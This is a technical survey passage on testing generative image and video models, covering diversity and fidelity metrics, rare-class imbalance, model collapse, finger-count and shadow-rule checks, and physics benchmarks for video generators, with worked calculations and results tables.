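Dombrowski and colleagues found an even larger gap for ultrasound videos of the heart. They matched 1,277 real test frames to a set of 7,465 training videos, and the matches covered 1,159 different videos. Frames from a published synthetic dataset covered only 692. After correction, the Image Retrieval Score was 14%. For this experiment they used an embedding trained to recognise whether two frames come from the same video, so the result depends much less on how a general-purpose network measures similarity.

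### How reliable the measures are

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures on artificial data for which they knew roughly what the answer should be. They ran 15 simple experiments, such as moving one bell curve away from another or removing groups from a mixture. They scored each measure on 30 pass-or-fail criteria, and every measure failed at least 12.

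| Measure | Aim | Criteria failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Fidelity | 19 |
| Density | Fidelity | 12 |
| Recall | Diversity | 21 |
| Coverage | Diversity | 17 |
| Four other pairs | Both | 17 to 21 |

Every measure failed the test in which one number of the embedding differs greatly and all the others are the same. For a tester who cares about a single feature, this is the most worrying failure. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. Two ordinary portraits are then typically 44.7 apart. If an eye patch shifts one number by 10, a portrait with an eye patch is typically 45.8 from an ordinary one. The extra 1.1 is about as large as the random variation in distance between ordinary portraits, so the nearest neighbours of a portrait with an eye patch will often be ordinary faces.

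All the measures also gave results that changed with the size of the dataset, many of them even at around 10,000 items. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none is fit for deciding whether a model is good in absolute terms. They answer the objection that artificial data are unrealistic by arguing that a measure that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This argument is persuasive for absolute scores but less so for comparing two similar models on the same data, where a shared error may cancel out. They also accept that an imperfect measure can be useful if its users know its flaws.

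Salvy and colleagues designed replacements with this criticism in mind. Clipped Density limits the radius of the ball around each real image to the median radius, and counts no generated image as more than fully realistic. In the example with six portraits, the density of 1.5 would become 5/6 before the final scaling. Clipped Coverage counts how many generated images fall in each ball, up to *k*, rather than only checking whether there is one. Salvy and colleagues then calibrated both scores so that replacing a share *x* of real images with pure noise lowers the score by *x*.

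Calibration makes the scores easier to interpret. On CIFAR-10 and on faces, the best scores were about 0.4, which is what a set of 40% real images and 60% noise would score. This is only an equivalence, since no generator actually produces 60% noise. A GAN trained on about 110,000 chest X-rays scored 0.06 for density and 0.03 for coverage.

Clipped Density still fails 11 of the 30 criteria set by Räisä and colleagues, and Clipped Coverage fails 16. Salvy and colleagues dispute some of these failures. In one case, Clipped Coverage gave 0.947 for two identical distributions when the pass mark was 0.95. In another, the benchmark required coverage not to fall when a model added invented kinds, although a model does produce fewer examples of the real kinds when half its output is invented. Even if these objections are right, the new measures are only modestly better on this benchmark, and both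 still fail to detect a difference in one dimension among many.

A different repair is to report where a model goes wrong as well as by how much. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, train a network to estimate this quantity for each item *x*, where *p* is the real distribution and *q* the model's:

$$r(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\tfrac12\,[\,p(x)+q(x)\,]}$$

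The ratio is 1 where the model produces items at the right rate, 2 where it produces none and 0 where it produces items that do not occur in reality. An item the model produces at a third of the right rate has a ratio of 1.5. The tester can check which known attributes are associated with high ratios. The researchers applied this to handwritten digits, celebrity faces and data on gut bacteria, and found that even generators with high fidelity and good coverage concentrated on certain regions. Because the ratio is a learned estimate, it is least reliable where there are the fewest examples.

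### Variety lost to guidance

When a model loses variety in sampling instead of in training, guidance is the most common cause. At each step, a guided diffusion model estimates the noise twice, once with the label or prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{with}}-\varepsilon_{\text{without}})$$

At *w* = 1, this is the network's ordinary estimate for the label. Higher values of *w* push the image towards the label's most characteristic features, so a request for a teacher gives a more typical teacher. GANs have a similar setting called truncation, which restricts the generator's random input to its most common values.

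Coverage scores don't always reveal a loss of variety. Salvy and colleagues measured bedroom images from StyleGAN at three levels of truncation. Moderate truncation raised both fidelity and coverage, because the model filled the dense regions more thoroughly. Only stronger truncation lowered coverage, because many real bedroom images lost all their generated neighbours. On ImageNet, guidance raised the density of DiT-XL/2 from 0.83 to 1.65 and also raised coverage, but the uncovered photographs stayed uncovered. Testers should therefore count the real images that have no generated neighbours rather than rely on the average.

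The scores from Dombrowski and colleagues probably include some loss of this kind. DiT and LDM had the highest precision of the 13 models, at 0.94 to 0.96, and the lowest recall, the pattern that strong guidance produces. When the smaller-image version of DiT was run without labels, its recall rose from 0.34 to 0.76, and its Image Retrieval Score from 23% to 33%. But removing the label changes the task as well as the guidance, so keeping the label and setting *w* to 1 would be a cleaner test. EDM-2 XL, the best model with labels, scored only 3% without them, and its images were far from the real ones.

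A variant of this test leaves the network unchanged and alters only the sampling. Farnia and colleagues added to DiT a different kind of guidance that pushes new images away from ones already generated. The Vendi score rose from 604 to 751, recall rose from 0.11 to 0.16, and the images also came closer to the real ones overall. Since the network was the same, it must have learned some variety that ordinary sampling did not produce. Real images had a Vendi score of 1,748, so most of the gap remained.

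Guidance can't explain any variety missing from the brain-scan model's images, because the model used no labels or prompts. It also ran all 1,000 noise-removal steps, and the researchers kept every image, so any missing variety was most likely lost in training.

To find out why a feature is missing, a tester can first generate a new set with guidance and truncation off and the full number of steps, keeping the labels, and count the feature again. If it returns at about the right rate, the sampling settings removed it, and the developer can trade some fidelity for variety. If it does not return, the tester can prompt for it explicitly. Dombrowski and colleagues did this with DeepFloyd, a text-to-image model. The prompt "human" produced only women, but the model drew men when the prompt specified them. The network had learned to draw men, so the fault lay in how it handled an unspecific prompt.

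If the model does not generate a feature even when prompted for it, the tester can add noise to real images that show the feature and measure how well the network estimates that noise. An error much larger than for similar images without the feature suggests that the network never learned it. An ordinary error suggests that the network can represent the feature but that something in the sampling or the prompt suppresses it. If the network never learned the feature, the number of training images that show it helps to show whether the model needs more data, or instead a larger network or longer training.

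## Testing rare categories and their proportions

Testers often don't know how common a feature, such as an eye patch, was in a model's training data, because nobody has labelled every example in a collection of a billion images. In a controlled experiment, researchers can set how common the feature is. They usually take a labelled collection, remove most examples of one class or feature, and train a model on the rest. They then measure how often the model produces the rare item and how good its examples are. They compare the results with those of a second model trained on a balanced collection, because models can get proportions wrong even when nothing is rare.

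### A feature that occurs in only one class

In *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?*, Haider and colleagues (2025) used an extreme version of this design. They coloured handwritten digits red or green. In the balanced collection, half the images of each digit were green. In the skewed collection, every 1 was green and every other digit was red. They repeated the experiment with the digit 2 in place of 1, with thinner, thicker, swollen or broken strokes in place of the colour, and with photographs in which every Volkswagen was white and every Toyota was black.

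They trained a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (VAE) on each collection without labels. A VAE learns to compress images into short lists of numbers and to rebuild images from them. They generated 1,000 images from each model and used two classifiers to identify the digit and the feature in each image.

The GAN trained on the skewed collection made 87% of its 1s green, but only about 1% of its other digits. The GAN trained on the balanced collection made 35% of its 1s green. Haider and colleagues concluded that the first GAN had memorised the link between green and 1 instead of learning that any digit could be green. By the same criterion, the diffusion model memorised every feature they tested on the digits, and the VAE memorised them less strongly.

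A model that matched its training data perfectly would also fail this test, because it would make every 1 green and no other digit green. The experiment measures whether a model extends a feature to cases where it has never seen that feature, which is more than completeness requires. This still matters in medicine, and the researchers give the example of Brugada syndrome, a rare heart disorder that doctors find mostly in people in their 30s and 40s but that can also affect children. A model trained only on adult cases will probably not generate a child's heart trace with the syndrome, because its data contains no such traces. The balanced collection is a better test of proportions. Half of its 1s were green, so the GAN's 35% was wrong even for a common feature.

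Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The significance test assumes 1,000 images of each digit, but 1,000 was the total for all ten digits. With about 100 images of each, a rate has to differ from 50% by about ten percentage points, rather than three, to be significant. The gap between 87% and 35% is large enough to be significant in either case.

The researchers traced part of the GAN's behaviour to its discriminator. After training on the skewed collection, the discriminator scored real images of 1s differently depending on their colour, which it did not do after balanced training. Penalising large discriminator scores for the first 80 of 200 passes through the data narrowed the difference between colours. The penalty helped with some features of the digits but worked in only one case with the cars.

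### Rare classes that borrow from common ones

In a less extreme design, every class appears but some are much rarer than others. For *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the number of images per class fell steadily from 5,000 aeroplanes to 50 trucks. After balanced training, the classes were moderately well separated in the network's middle layer, which represents what an image shows. After imbalanced training, the rare classes lay inside the clusters of common ones, and the images generated for rare classes mixed in features of common classes. In a similar experiment with 100 classes, one model generated small tulips surrounded by too much grass, which the researchers attribute to the animal photographs in the training set.

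A shortage of examples did not fully explain the overlap between representations. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained on balanced collections with as few as 100 images per class, the representations scattered instead. With 50 images per class, the model produced near-copies of its training images, at most mirrored. With 50 trucks among 5,000 aeroplanes, it borrowed from the aeroplanes when generating trucks. The evidence is mostly visual, from two-dimensional maps that can distort distances, though three mapping methods gave similar pictures. If the finding is right, a hospital could make its generated tumours worse by adding thousands of healthy scans.

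Their remedy, CORAL, adds a training penalty that pulls together the middle-layer representations of images from the same class and pushes different classes apart. They compared it with two earlier methods. CBDM pushes the model towards a balanced mix of classes, and T2H transfers knowledge between common and rare classes. The table gives FID, with recall in brackets.

| Training data | Ordinary diffusion model | CBDM | T2H | CORAL |
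|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 | 6.17 (0.52) | 5.62 (0.57) | 7.01 (0.54) | 5.32 (0.59) |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 to 1 | 13.05 (0.53) | 12.74 (0.56) | 12.80 (0.55) | 11.03 (0.56) |
| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | 7.70 (0.50) | 6.02 (0.56) | 6.78 (0.54) | 5.37 (0.59) |
| Faces by hair colour | 10.28 (0.52) | 8.74 (0.57) | not tested | 8.12 (0.59) |

CORAL had the lowest FID in every row, but much of its gain may have little to do with rarity. It also lowered FID by 14% on the full, balanced CIFAR-10, from 3.84 to 3.30, the same percentage as on the 100-to-1 version. The best evidence that it helps rare classes comes from the 1,000-to-1 version, which contains only five trucks. CORAL lowered the FID for trucks in that version by about 12% compared with the ordinary model, whereas CBDM and T2H both raised it.

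*Principled Long-Tailed Generative Modeling via Diffusion Models* (Das, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that adds a term to the training loss so that the models for different classes learn from one another. It also proves a bound on the error for the worst class, but the bound is of order ε + 1, so it does not approach zero as ε shrinks.

Some researchers have also tried replacing the Gaussian noise normally used in diffusion models with heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common, hoping that the model would reach rare regions more often. In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) argue that this makes training harder. Generation starts from pure noise, which only approximates a fully noised image. In their analysis, the error from this approximation shrinks exponentially with the number of steps *T* for a heavy-tailed model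 called DLPM, but only as 1/√*T* for a Gaussian one. However, DLPM's training errors accumulate in proportion to *T*, and with limited data they can outweigh this advantage. These are bounds on the error under different assumptions, so they don't prove that either model is better.

Gaussian noise did better than heavy-tailed noise in experiments with small models trained on a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class had ten times as many images as its rarest. The ordinary Gaussian model produced 56.3% of the expected share of rare-class images, counting only those that passed a quality filter, while two heavy-tailed models, DLPM and t-EDM, produced 11.3% and 5.6%. Even the best result was poor. Each model had only one final training run, and larger models might behave differently.

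Cherkaoui and colleagues also ran the heavy-tailed models with the network's output set to zero. On artificial data, t-EDM produced extreme values almost as accurately this way as it did after training, so those values must have come from the noise. A tester who checks only how often extreme values occur could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had learned to produce them. The heavy-tailed models did learn useful tails for the sizes of wildfires, where each item is a single number.

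### Every group, but in the wrong proportions

A diffusion model can produce every kind of image and still get the proportions wrong. Estimating the noise in an image is equivalent to estimating the score function, which is the gradient of the log-probability and has nothing to do with a quality score. Suppose that a share γ of images are 1s, with distribution *p*₁, and the rest are 8s. The two look so different that the distribution of 8s is practically zero near any 1. There, the log-probability of an image is

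$$\log p(x) \approx \log \gamma + \log p_1(x)$$

Log γ is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient. Near an image of a 1, the score function is therefore the same whether 1s make up 40% of images or 80%. It depends on γ only in the gap between the groups, where there are almost no training images.

Adding enough noise makes the two groups overlap. In the overlap, the score function is an average of the groups' score functions, with weights that depend on γ. Diffusion models train at many noise levels, so they can learn the proportions from the intermediate ones.

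Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, worked out when this succeeds. Their measure of sensitivity, *L*, is the smallest ratio of the error in the score functions, averaged over noise levels, to the squared error in γ. If a model's average score-function error is *ℓ*, its estimate of γ therefore satisfies

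$$(\hat\gamma-\gamma)^2 \le \frac{\ell}{L}$$

If *L* is large, a model with a low loss must have nearly the right proportions. For two bell curves of the same shape, *L* provably stays above a positive bound that does not depend on how many numbers describe an item.

They then tested a mixture of handwritten digits in which 40% were 1s. With an ordinary noise schedule, which sets how much noise the model handles at each step, the share of 1s among the generated images was within 1% of the correct value. With a schedule that made *L* ten times smaller, the share was off by 31% of the correct value, or about 12 percentage points. The images looked about as good in both cases. In a separate test on bell curves, they used the exact score function, which removed all training error. Because the sampler took only 100 steps, the proportions still became less accurate as *L* fell, but the centre and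 spread of each group remained correct. Developers sometimes change the noise schedule to generate images faster, and they should recount the classes when they do.

The theorem is much less useful for rare groups. Its guaranteed minimum for *L* shrinks very quickly as the mixture becomes more unequal. For a group of one item in 10,000, the minimum is below 10⁻³⁰, which places no practical limit on the error. That minimum is probably too pessimistic, since *L* was lowest for equal mixtures when Dennehy and colleagues computed it numerically. But their generated samples came from mixtures in which each group was at least 40% of the data, so the experiments don't show that diffusion models get the rate of a rare tumour right.

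### Rare features during long training

The length of training also affects the proportions. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, asked whether a model that trains for too long memorises unusual examples first. It might, because unusual examples account for much of the loss that remains once a model has learned the general pattern. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 different strings, built from a tree of rules that allowed more than six billion, and made some rules much rarer than others.

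The models first learned to generate new strings that obeyed the rules, and later began to reproduce training strings, starting with those made of common parts. No string appeared twice in the training data, so duplicates can't explain this. Just before copying became widespread, the models produced what the researchers call "slop", with too many strings that followed the most common rule and too few that followed the rarer ones.

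The same pattern appeared in photographs. A model was trained on 10,000 celebrity portraits, and 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, were used to estimate how typical each face was. The model reproduced typical faces earlier than unusual ones, and before it began copying, its generated faces became more typical on average. A smaller model stayed in this phase longer. Its FID rose during the phase but the larger model's did not, so this problem can occur without a rise in FID.

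For the strings, the test loss generally began to rise before the proportions went wrong, so stopping at the lowest test loss would usually have avoided the problem. But the two can happen close together, and a developer who saves the model only occasionally may choose a version that already neglects rare features. The earlier experiments by Garnier-Brun and colleagues are another reason not to rely on the loss alone, because a model leaned towards its training faces before the test loss reached its minimum. It is also unclear whether language models behave the same way. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies that found rare or unusual texts overrepresented among those that language models memorise.

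### Training a classifier on generated images

Counting features requires a list of them, but another check needs only class labels. The tester generates a labelled training set, trains a classifier on it, and measures its accuracy on real photographs. A second classifier, trained on real photographs, provides the baseline. If the generated images of trucks, for example, are too uniform, the first classifier will fail to recognise many real trucks.

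In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) applied this check to ImageNet. They replaced every training photograph with a generated image of the same class.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.09% | 2.47 |
| VQ-VAE-2, a model that generates compressed codes and decodes them into images | 54.83% | 38.05 |
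| BigGAN-deep, a GAN | 42.65% | 11.78 |
| BigGAN-deep with very strong truncation | 5.11% | 20.75 |

BigGAN-deep had a much better FID than VQ-VAE-2 but was a much worse source of training data. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, though it did slightly better than the baseline on six classes, including red foxes and strawberries. The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised at least one photograph in every class. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so a classifier that scored zero on a class could still have a true accuracy of up to about 6% on it.

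Later generators came much closer to real data. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), a classifier trained on images from Imagen, a Google text-to-image model fine-tuned on ImageNet, reached 69.24% accuracy. For some classes, the generated images were better training data than the real ones.

Newer models have not continued this progress when used without such extra training. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 openly available text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, using each to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. Classifiers trained on real photographs reached 73.0% accuracy. With generated images, accuracy declined as the models became newer, even though the newer models followed prompts better. Object detection, in which the trained network also has to locate each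 object, showed the same decline. Average precision, the standard score for that task, was 20.2 with real photographs, 11.9 with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image (2025).

The decline occurred when the prompt was only the class name. Detailed captions that a language model wrote from real photographs raised both coverage and accuracy, especially for the models that did worst with class names. The models could therefore produce some of the variety that was missing with short prompts. The captions are a best case, because a developer who needs synthetic data usually has no real photographs to describe.

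Errors in texture, as well as missing variety, lowered accuracy. Classifiers that saw only the shapes in the images lost less accuracy than classifiers that relied on texture, and captions hardly improved the texture. To test one source of the texture errors, Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the image compressors that these generators use. This lowered accuracy from 73.0% to about 70%, and from 51.6% to about 38% when the classifier saw only fine detail. Testers can use the same control to distinguish compression damage from a failure to generate some kinds of image.

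A generative model can do well overall and still reproduce some classes poorly. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced some classes better than others, and that this affected classifiers' accuracy on each class. Balanced prompting can help. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025), researchers adapted diffusion models to particular groups of images and generated equal numbers from each group. Classifiers trained only on these images had surprisingly high accuracy on real images from the group they classified worst.

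A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that copies its training set scores as well as real data, and that a generator can score well while also producing images unlike anything real. The classifier also needs only enough information to tell the classes apart. If the generator never produces a rare kind of truck, the classifier may still recognise that kind as a truck, and even if it doesn't, the average accuracy will hardly change. To test whether a generator captures a rare tumour, the tester has to label the real scans by tumour type and report the accuracy for each type.

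### Training models on their own output

Generated data increasingly end up in training sets, so a small omission in one model can grow in its successors. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare cases first, an effect they called model collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each model samples rare events less often, so the next one has fewer of them in its training data.

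Chance alone can remove a rare feature when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose the first model produces a feature at the correct rate of one in 10,000, each later model trains on 10,000 samples from the one before it, and every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set. Once the feature is missing from a training set, it can't return. The chance that it has disappeared is 37% after one round, as in the earlier calculation, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

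Models also tend to underproduce rare features, which makes the loss faster. Suppose that each model produces a feature at a fraction *f* of its rate in the training data, and that a share α of each training set consists of fresh real data, where the feature's rate is *p*. If the previous model's rate was *r*, the next model's rate is *f*[α*p* + (1−α)*r*], and over many rounds it settles at

$$r^{*}=\frac{f\alpha}{1-f(1-\alpha)}\,p$$

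| Share of real data in each round | Final rate if each model produces 90% of the rate it saw | Final rate if each model produces 50% of the rate it saw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 47% of the real rate | 9% of the real rate |
| 50% | 82% of the real rate | 33% of the real rate |
| All | 90% of the real rate | 50% of the real rate |

Real data therefore prevent the feature from vanishing in this simple calculation, but they don't restore its correct rate. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses the same kind of mixture for diffusion models and shows that truncation, one of four sources of error, is enough by itself to make the models drift from the real distribution.

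Replies to the *Nature* result mostly address when collapse happens. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data each round retains, and how the size of the training set changes. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) describes several studies in which keeping all earlier real and generated data, instead of replacing it each round, prevented complete collapse.

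A model that avoids complete collapse could still lose rare features, such as rare tumours, while keeping most of its variety. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions of collapse in use, including any loss of performance compared with training on real data alone and underrepresentation of items from the tail. A tester should therefore ask which definition a claim of stability uses. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* is more useful for testing rare categories because it forecasts the chance that a model's coverage of a particular rare group will fall below a chosen fraction of the correct level within a given number of rounds.

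Filtering the generated data can make the problem worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that can't share their records, such as separate hospitals. If a hospital keeps only the generated scans that resemble its own, it discards rare conditions that its own patients don't have. The paper proves that such filtering speeds up collapse. In its experiments on skewed data, filtering against one organisation's records failed to preserve diversity, while using a shared reference, built from several organisations without exchanging the raw data, reduced the loss. A hospital that filters this way should check each rare condition both after training and after filtering, because the filter can remove rare scans that the generator produced correctly.

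## Testing rules, counts and physical consistency

A hand should have five fingers, the shadows in a photograph should all point away from the sun, and a dropped ball should keep falling until something stops it. Each of these features is a relation between parts of an item, so a model can draw every part well and still get the relation wrong, as with the mismatched earrings.

Suppose a model drew a hand one finger at a time and, after each finger, had an 80% chance of adding another, however many it had already drawn. Its hands would have five fingers on average, and every finger would look right next to its neighbours, but only 8% of the hands would have exactly five. Real image generators process the whole image together and do far better than this, but they still face the difficulty that a convincing finger contains no information about how many others there are.

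FID barely registers such errors. It was zero in the earlier example of a model that gave half its portraits an impossible combination of hats, glasses and beards. Even when a broken rule does change the mean and covariance, the effect can be small. Suppose that one number in the embedding were an exact finger count, and that 5% of generated hands had six fingers while every real hand had five. The generated mean would be off by 0.05 and the generated variance would be 0.0475 instead of zero, so FID would rise by

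$$0.05^2 + 0.0475 = 0.05$$

Real validation photographs from ImageNet score 1.68, over 30 times as much. Precision probably does no better, because a hand with six fingers looks much like one with five and would usually lie inside the balls around real hands.

Comparing the pixels of a generated video with those of a matching real one can give a poor measure of how accurately objects move. *RigidBench* (2026) scored eight video models on 100 examples of solid objects in motion. Seedance 2.0 Fast had a lower error in the objects' three-dimensional paths than each of the six models outside the Seedance family on at least 65% of the examples. Yet both Seedance models, which had the most accurate motion, had lower image similarity than each of those six on at least 91% of the examples.

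### Synthetic images with a known rule

A tester who makes the training images can write the rule down exactly. Han, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* They had noticed that two large text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev, drew shadows in the wrong direction and mirror reflections that didn't match the objects. They designed four kinds of simple picture, each with a broad rule and an exact one. In one, a sun casts the shadow of a pole. The broad rule puts the sun and the shadow on opposite sides of the pole. The exact rule puts the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow in a straight line, which determines the shadow's length.

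They trained a diffusion model on 2,000 to 4,000 pictures of each kind, each 32 by 32 pixels, and generated 2,000 new ones. A program separated the elements by colour, checked that they were all there, and measured them. On the training pictures, the program's measurements fit the exact rule almost perfectly, so measurement error can't explain the results for the generated ones. An R² of 1 means the measurements fall exactly on a straight line.

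| Picture | Exact rule | Generated pictures without the expected elements | R² for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun, pole top and shadow tip in line | 30% | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles in perspective | Lengths in proportion to distances | 40% | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | One radius √2 times the other | 42% | 0.57 |
| Two squares | One side 1.5 times the other | 25% | 0.79 |

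Only one generated picture broke a broad rule, and Han and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn broad rules but struggle with exact ones. The conclusion about exact rules held with up to 40,000 training pictures, larger images and newer network designs. The conclusion about broad rules is too generous, because the count of one violation leaves out pictures that lacked an expected element. These made up between a quarter and two fifths of the pictures, and a picture with no shadow breaks a rule even broader than the one about which side the shadow falls on.

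The researchers also prove that a small network trained in the usual way keeps a constant error on a rule linking two patches of an image. But the network in their proof processes each patch separately, so it can't compare them. Real image generators can compare distant parts of an image, so the theorem doesn't show that the training method itself prevents a model from learning exact rules.

Han and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise pictures that obeyed the exact rule and used it to guide generation. This raised R² from 0.85 to 0.90 for the shadows and from 0.57 to 0.67 for the circles. The classifier was right on only 60% to 80% of new pictures, so checking whether a picture obeyed the rule was also hard. Developers can use this method only for rules that somebody has already written down.

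### Hands with the wrong number of fingers

Extra fingers were once the best-known fault of image generators. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, proposed that such images come from the gaps between groups of real images. They trained a diffusion model on pictures with three columns, each with a 50% chance of containing its own shape: a triangle on the left, a square in the middle and a pentagon on the right. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did.

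To find the cause, they trained a model on single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million numbers it generated fell between the clusters, where there were no training data. The score function, which steers a sample as the model removes noise, should jump sharply at the midpoint between two clusters, because numbers on either side belong to different clusters. The network learned a smooth slope instead, so samples near the midpoint were pushed too weakly in either direction and stayed there. When the researchers used the exact score function, no samples fell in the gaps. Fewer samples fell in the gaps when the clusters were further apart or there were more training data.

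They next trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. They labelled a batch of its output by eye and found 88 hands with five fingers and 40 with too many or too few, a failure rate of 31%. The link between the incorrect hands and the gaps is plausible but less certain than for the single numbers, because nobody can compute the exact score function for photographs, and the evidence that the network interpolates between groups of pictures comes from a two-dimensional map of its middle layer for the shapes.

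The explanation led to a useful detector. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the finished image, and for faulty samples this prediction kept changing late in the process. A filter based on this variation removed 95% of the faulty shape pictures and kept 95% of the good ones. For hands, it removed 80% of the faulty pictures and kept 81% of the good ones. At those rates, filtering the labelled batch of hands would leave about 8 faulty pictures and 71 good ones, cutting the failure rate from 31% to 10%.

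### Writing a rule check and reading its failure rate

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a newer generator draws the wrong number of fingers. A real hand holding a cup may show only three, so the tester limits the test to hands with no hidden fingers and writes a program that labels each hand "five", "another number" or "unreadable".

Before checking any generated images, the tester measures the program's errors. The program cannot read 60 of 1,060 real photographs and miscounts the fingers in 20 of the other 1,000, a false alarm rate of 2%. The tester also edits 200 photographs to add or remove a finger, and the program catches 180, or 90%.

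The tester then generates 1,200 hands. The program finds 200 unreadable and reports the wrong number for 65 of the other 1,000. If *x* is the true failure rate among readable hands, the program should flag 90% of the faulty ones and 2% of the rest, so

$$0.065 = 0.90x + 0.02(1-x), \qquad x = \frac{0.065-0.02}{0.90-0.02} = 5.1\%$$

Chance variation in the two sets of 1,000 images gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 7%.

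The unreadable images could change this result more than chance could. If generated hands were unreadable as often as hands in real photographs, the program would have failed to read about 68 of the 1,200, but it failed on 132 more than that. If all the extra ones are malformed, 183 of the hands are faulty, or 15%. The tester should inspect a sample of the unreadable images by eye, since discarding them would repeat the mistake of counting only the pictures that contain every element.

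An average rate can also hide where the failures occur. If 800 of the readable hands are open and 200 are holding something, a 5.1% average could come from a 2% failure rate for open hands and 17.5% for hands holding something. A user who wants pictures of people using tools would care about the 17.5%. The share of pictures with an error also grows with the number of hands in each picture. At 5.1% per hand, about 10% of portraits with two hands contain at least one error. As with FID, if the developer has already trained the generator on this check, the tester needs a different one.

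### Whether video models learn laws or copy cases

Simulated video allows a much stricter test because the tester knows every object's correct position. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a curve. They trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos, gave each model the first three frames of a new video, and compared the balls' speed in the generated frames with the correct speed.

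For speeds and sizes within the training range, larger models and more data steadily reduced the error. At constant speed, the best model's error was 0.012. Measuring the simulator's own videos in the same way gave an error of 0.010, so the model was almost as accurate as the measurement allowed. For speeds or sizes outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range, which was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 for a mid-sized model trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

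The models' failures suggest that they copied the nearest training case. One model learned only from fast balls, half moving left and half moving right. When the opening frames showed a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it reverse. Another learned from red balls and blue squares. Given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square immediately after the opening frames, with the same result in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Across pairs of properties, the models kept colour most reliably, followed by size, speed and shape.

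A model that matched its data perfectly could fail a test outside its training range, as in the earlier experiment with coloured digits. Tests on new combinations of familiar objects are closer to what users ask for. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes that each contained four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten of the combinations for testing. People judged whether the generated videos were physically implausible. The distance in the table is the video counterpart of FID.

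| Combinations in training | Model size (parameters) | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations | Distance from real videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% | 22.1 |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% | 19.7 |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% | 18.7 |
| 60 | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% | 21.4 |

With the larger model, the share of implausible videos for new combinations fell by 85%, while the distance fell by only 15%. The distance could also be almost the same when failure rates were very different. The model trained on six combinations had a distance of 18.2 on familiar combinations, with 3% of its videos implausible, while the model trained on 60 had a distance of 18.7 on new combinations, with 10% implausible. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from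 that of quantity. Still, it is good evidence that a model can learn to combine familiar parts correctly when its data contain enough combinations.

### Physics benchmarks for real video

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) compares generated videos with filmed experiments, because real video has no simulator to supply the correct answer. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, contains 66 experiments, such as a ball knocking over dominoes, each performed twice and filmed from three angles. A model receives the start of a video, as a single frame or a short clip, and generates the next five seconds. Four measures compare the result with the real footage. Three measure the overlap in where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. The fourth is the average squared difference between pixels.

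Since no experiment plays out identically twice, the comparison between the two real performances sets the standard. A corrected version, *Physics-IQ Verified* by Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), scores each video as

$$s=\frac14\left[\min\left(1,\frac{r_{\mathrm{MSE}}}{v_{\mathrm{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{M}\min\left(1,\frac{v_M}{r_M}\right)\right]$$

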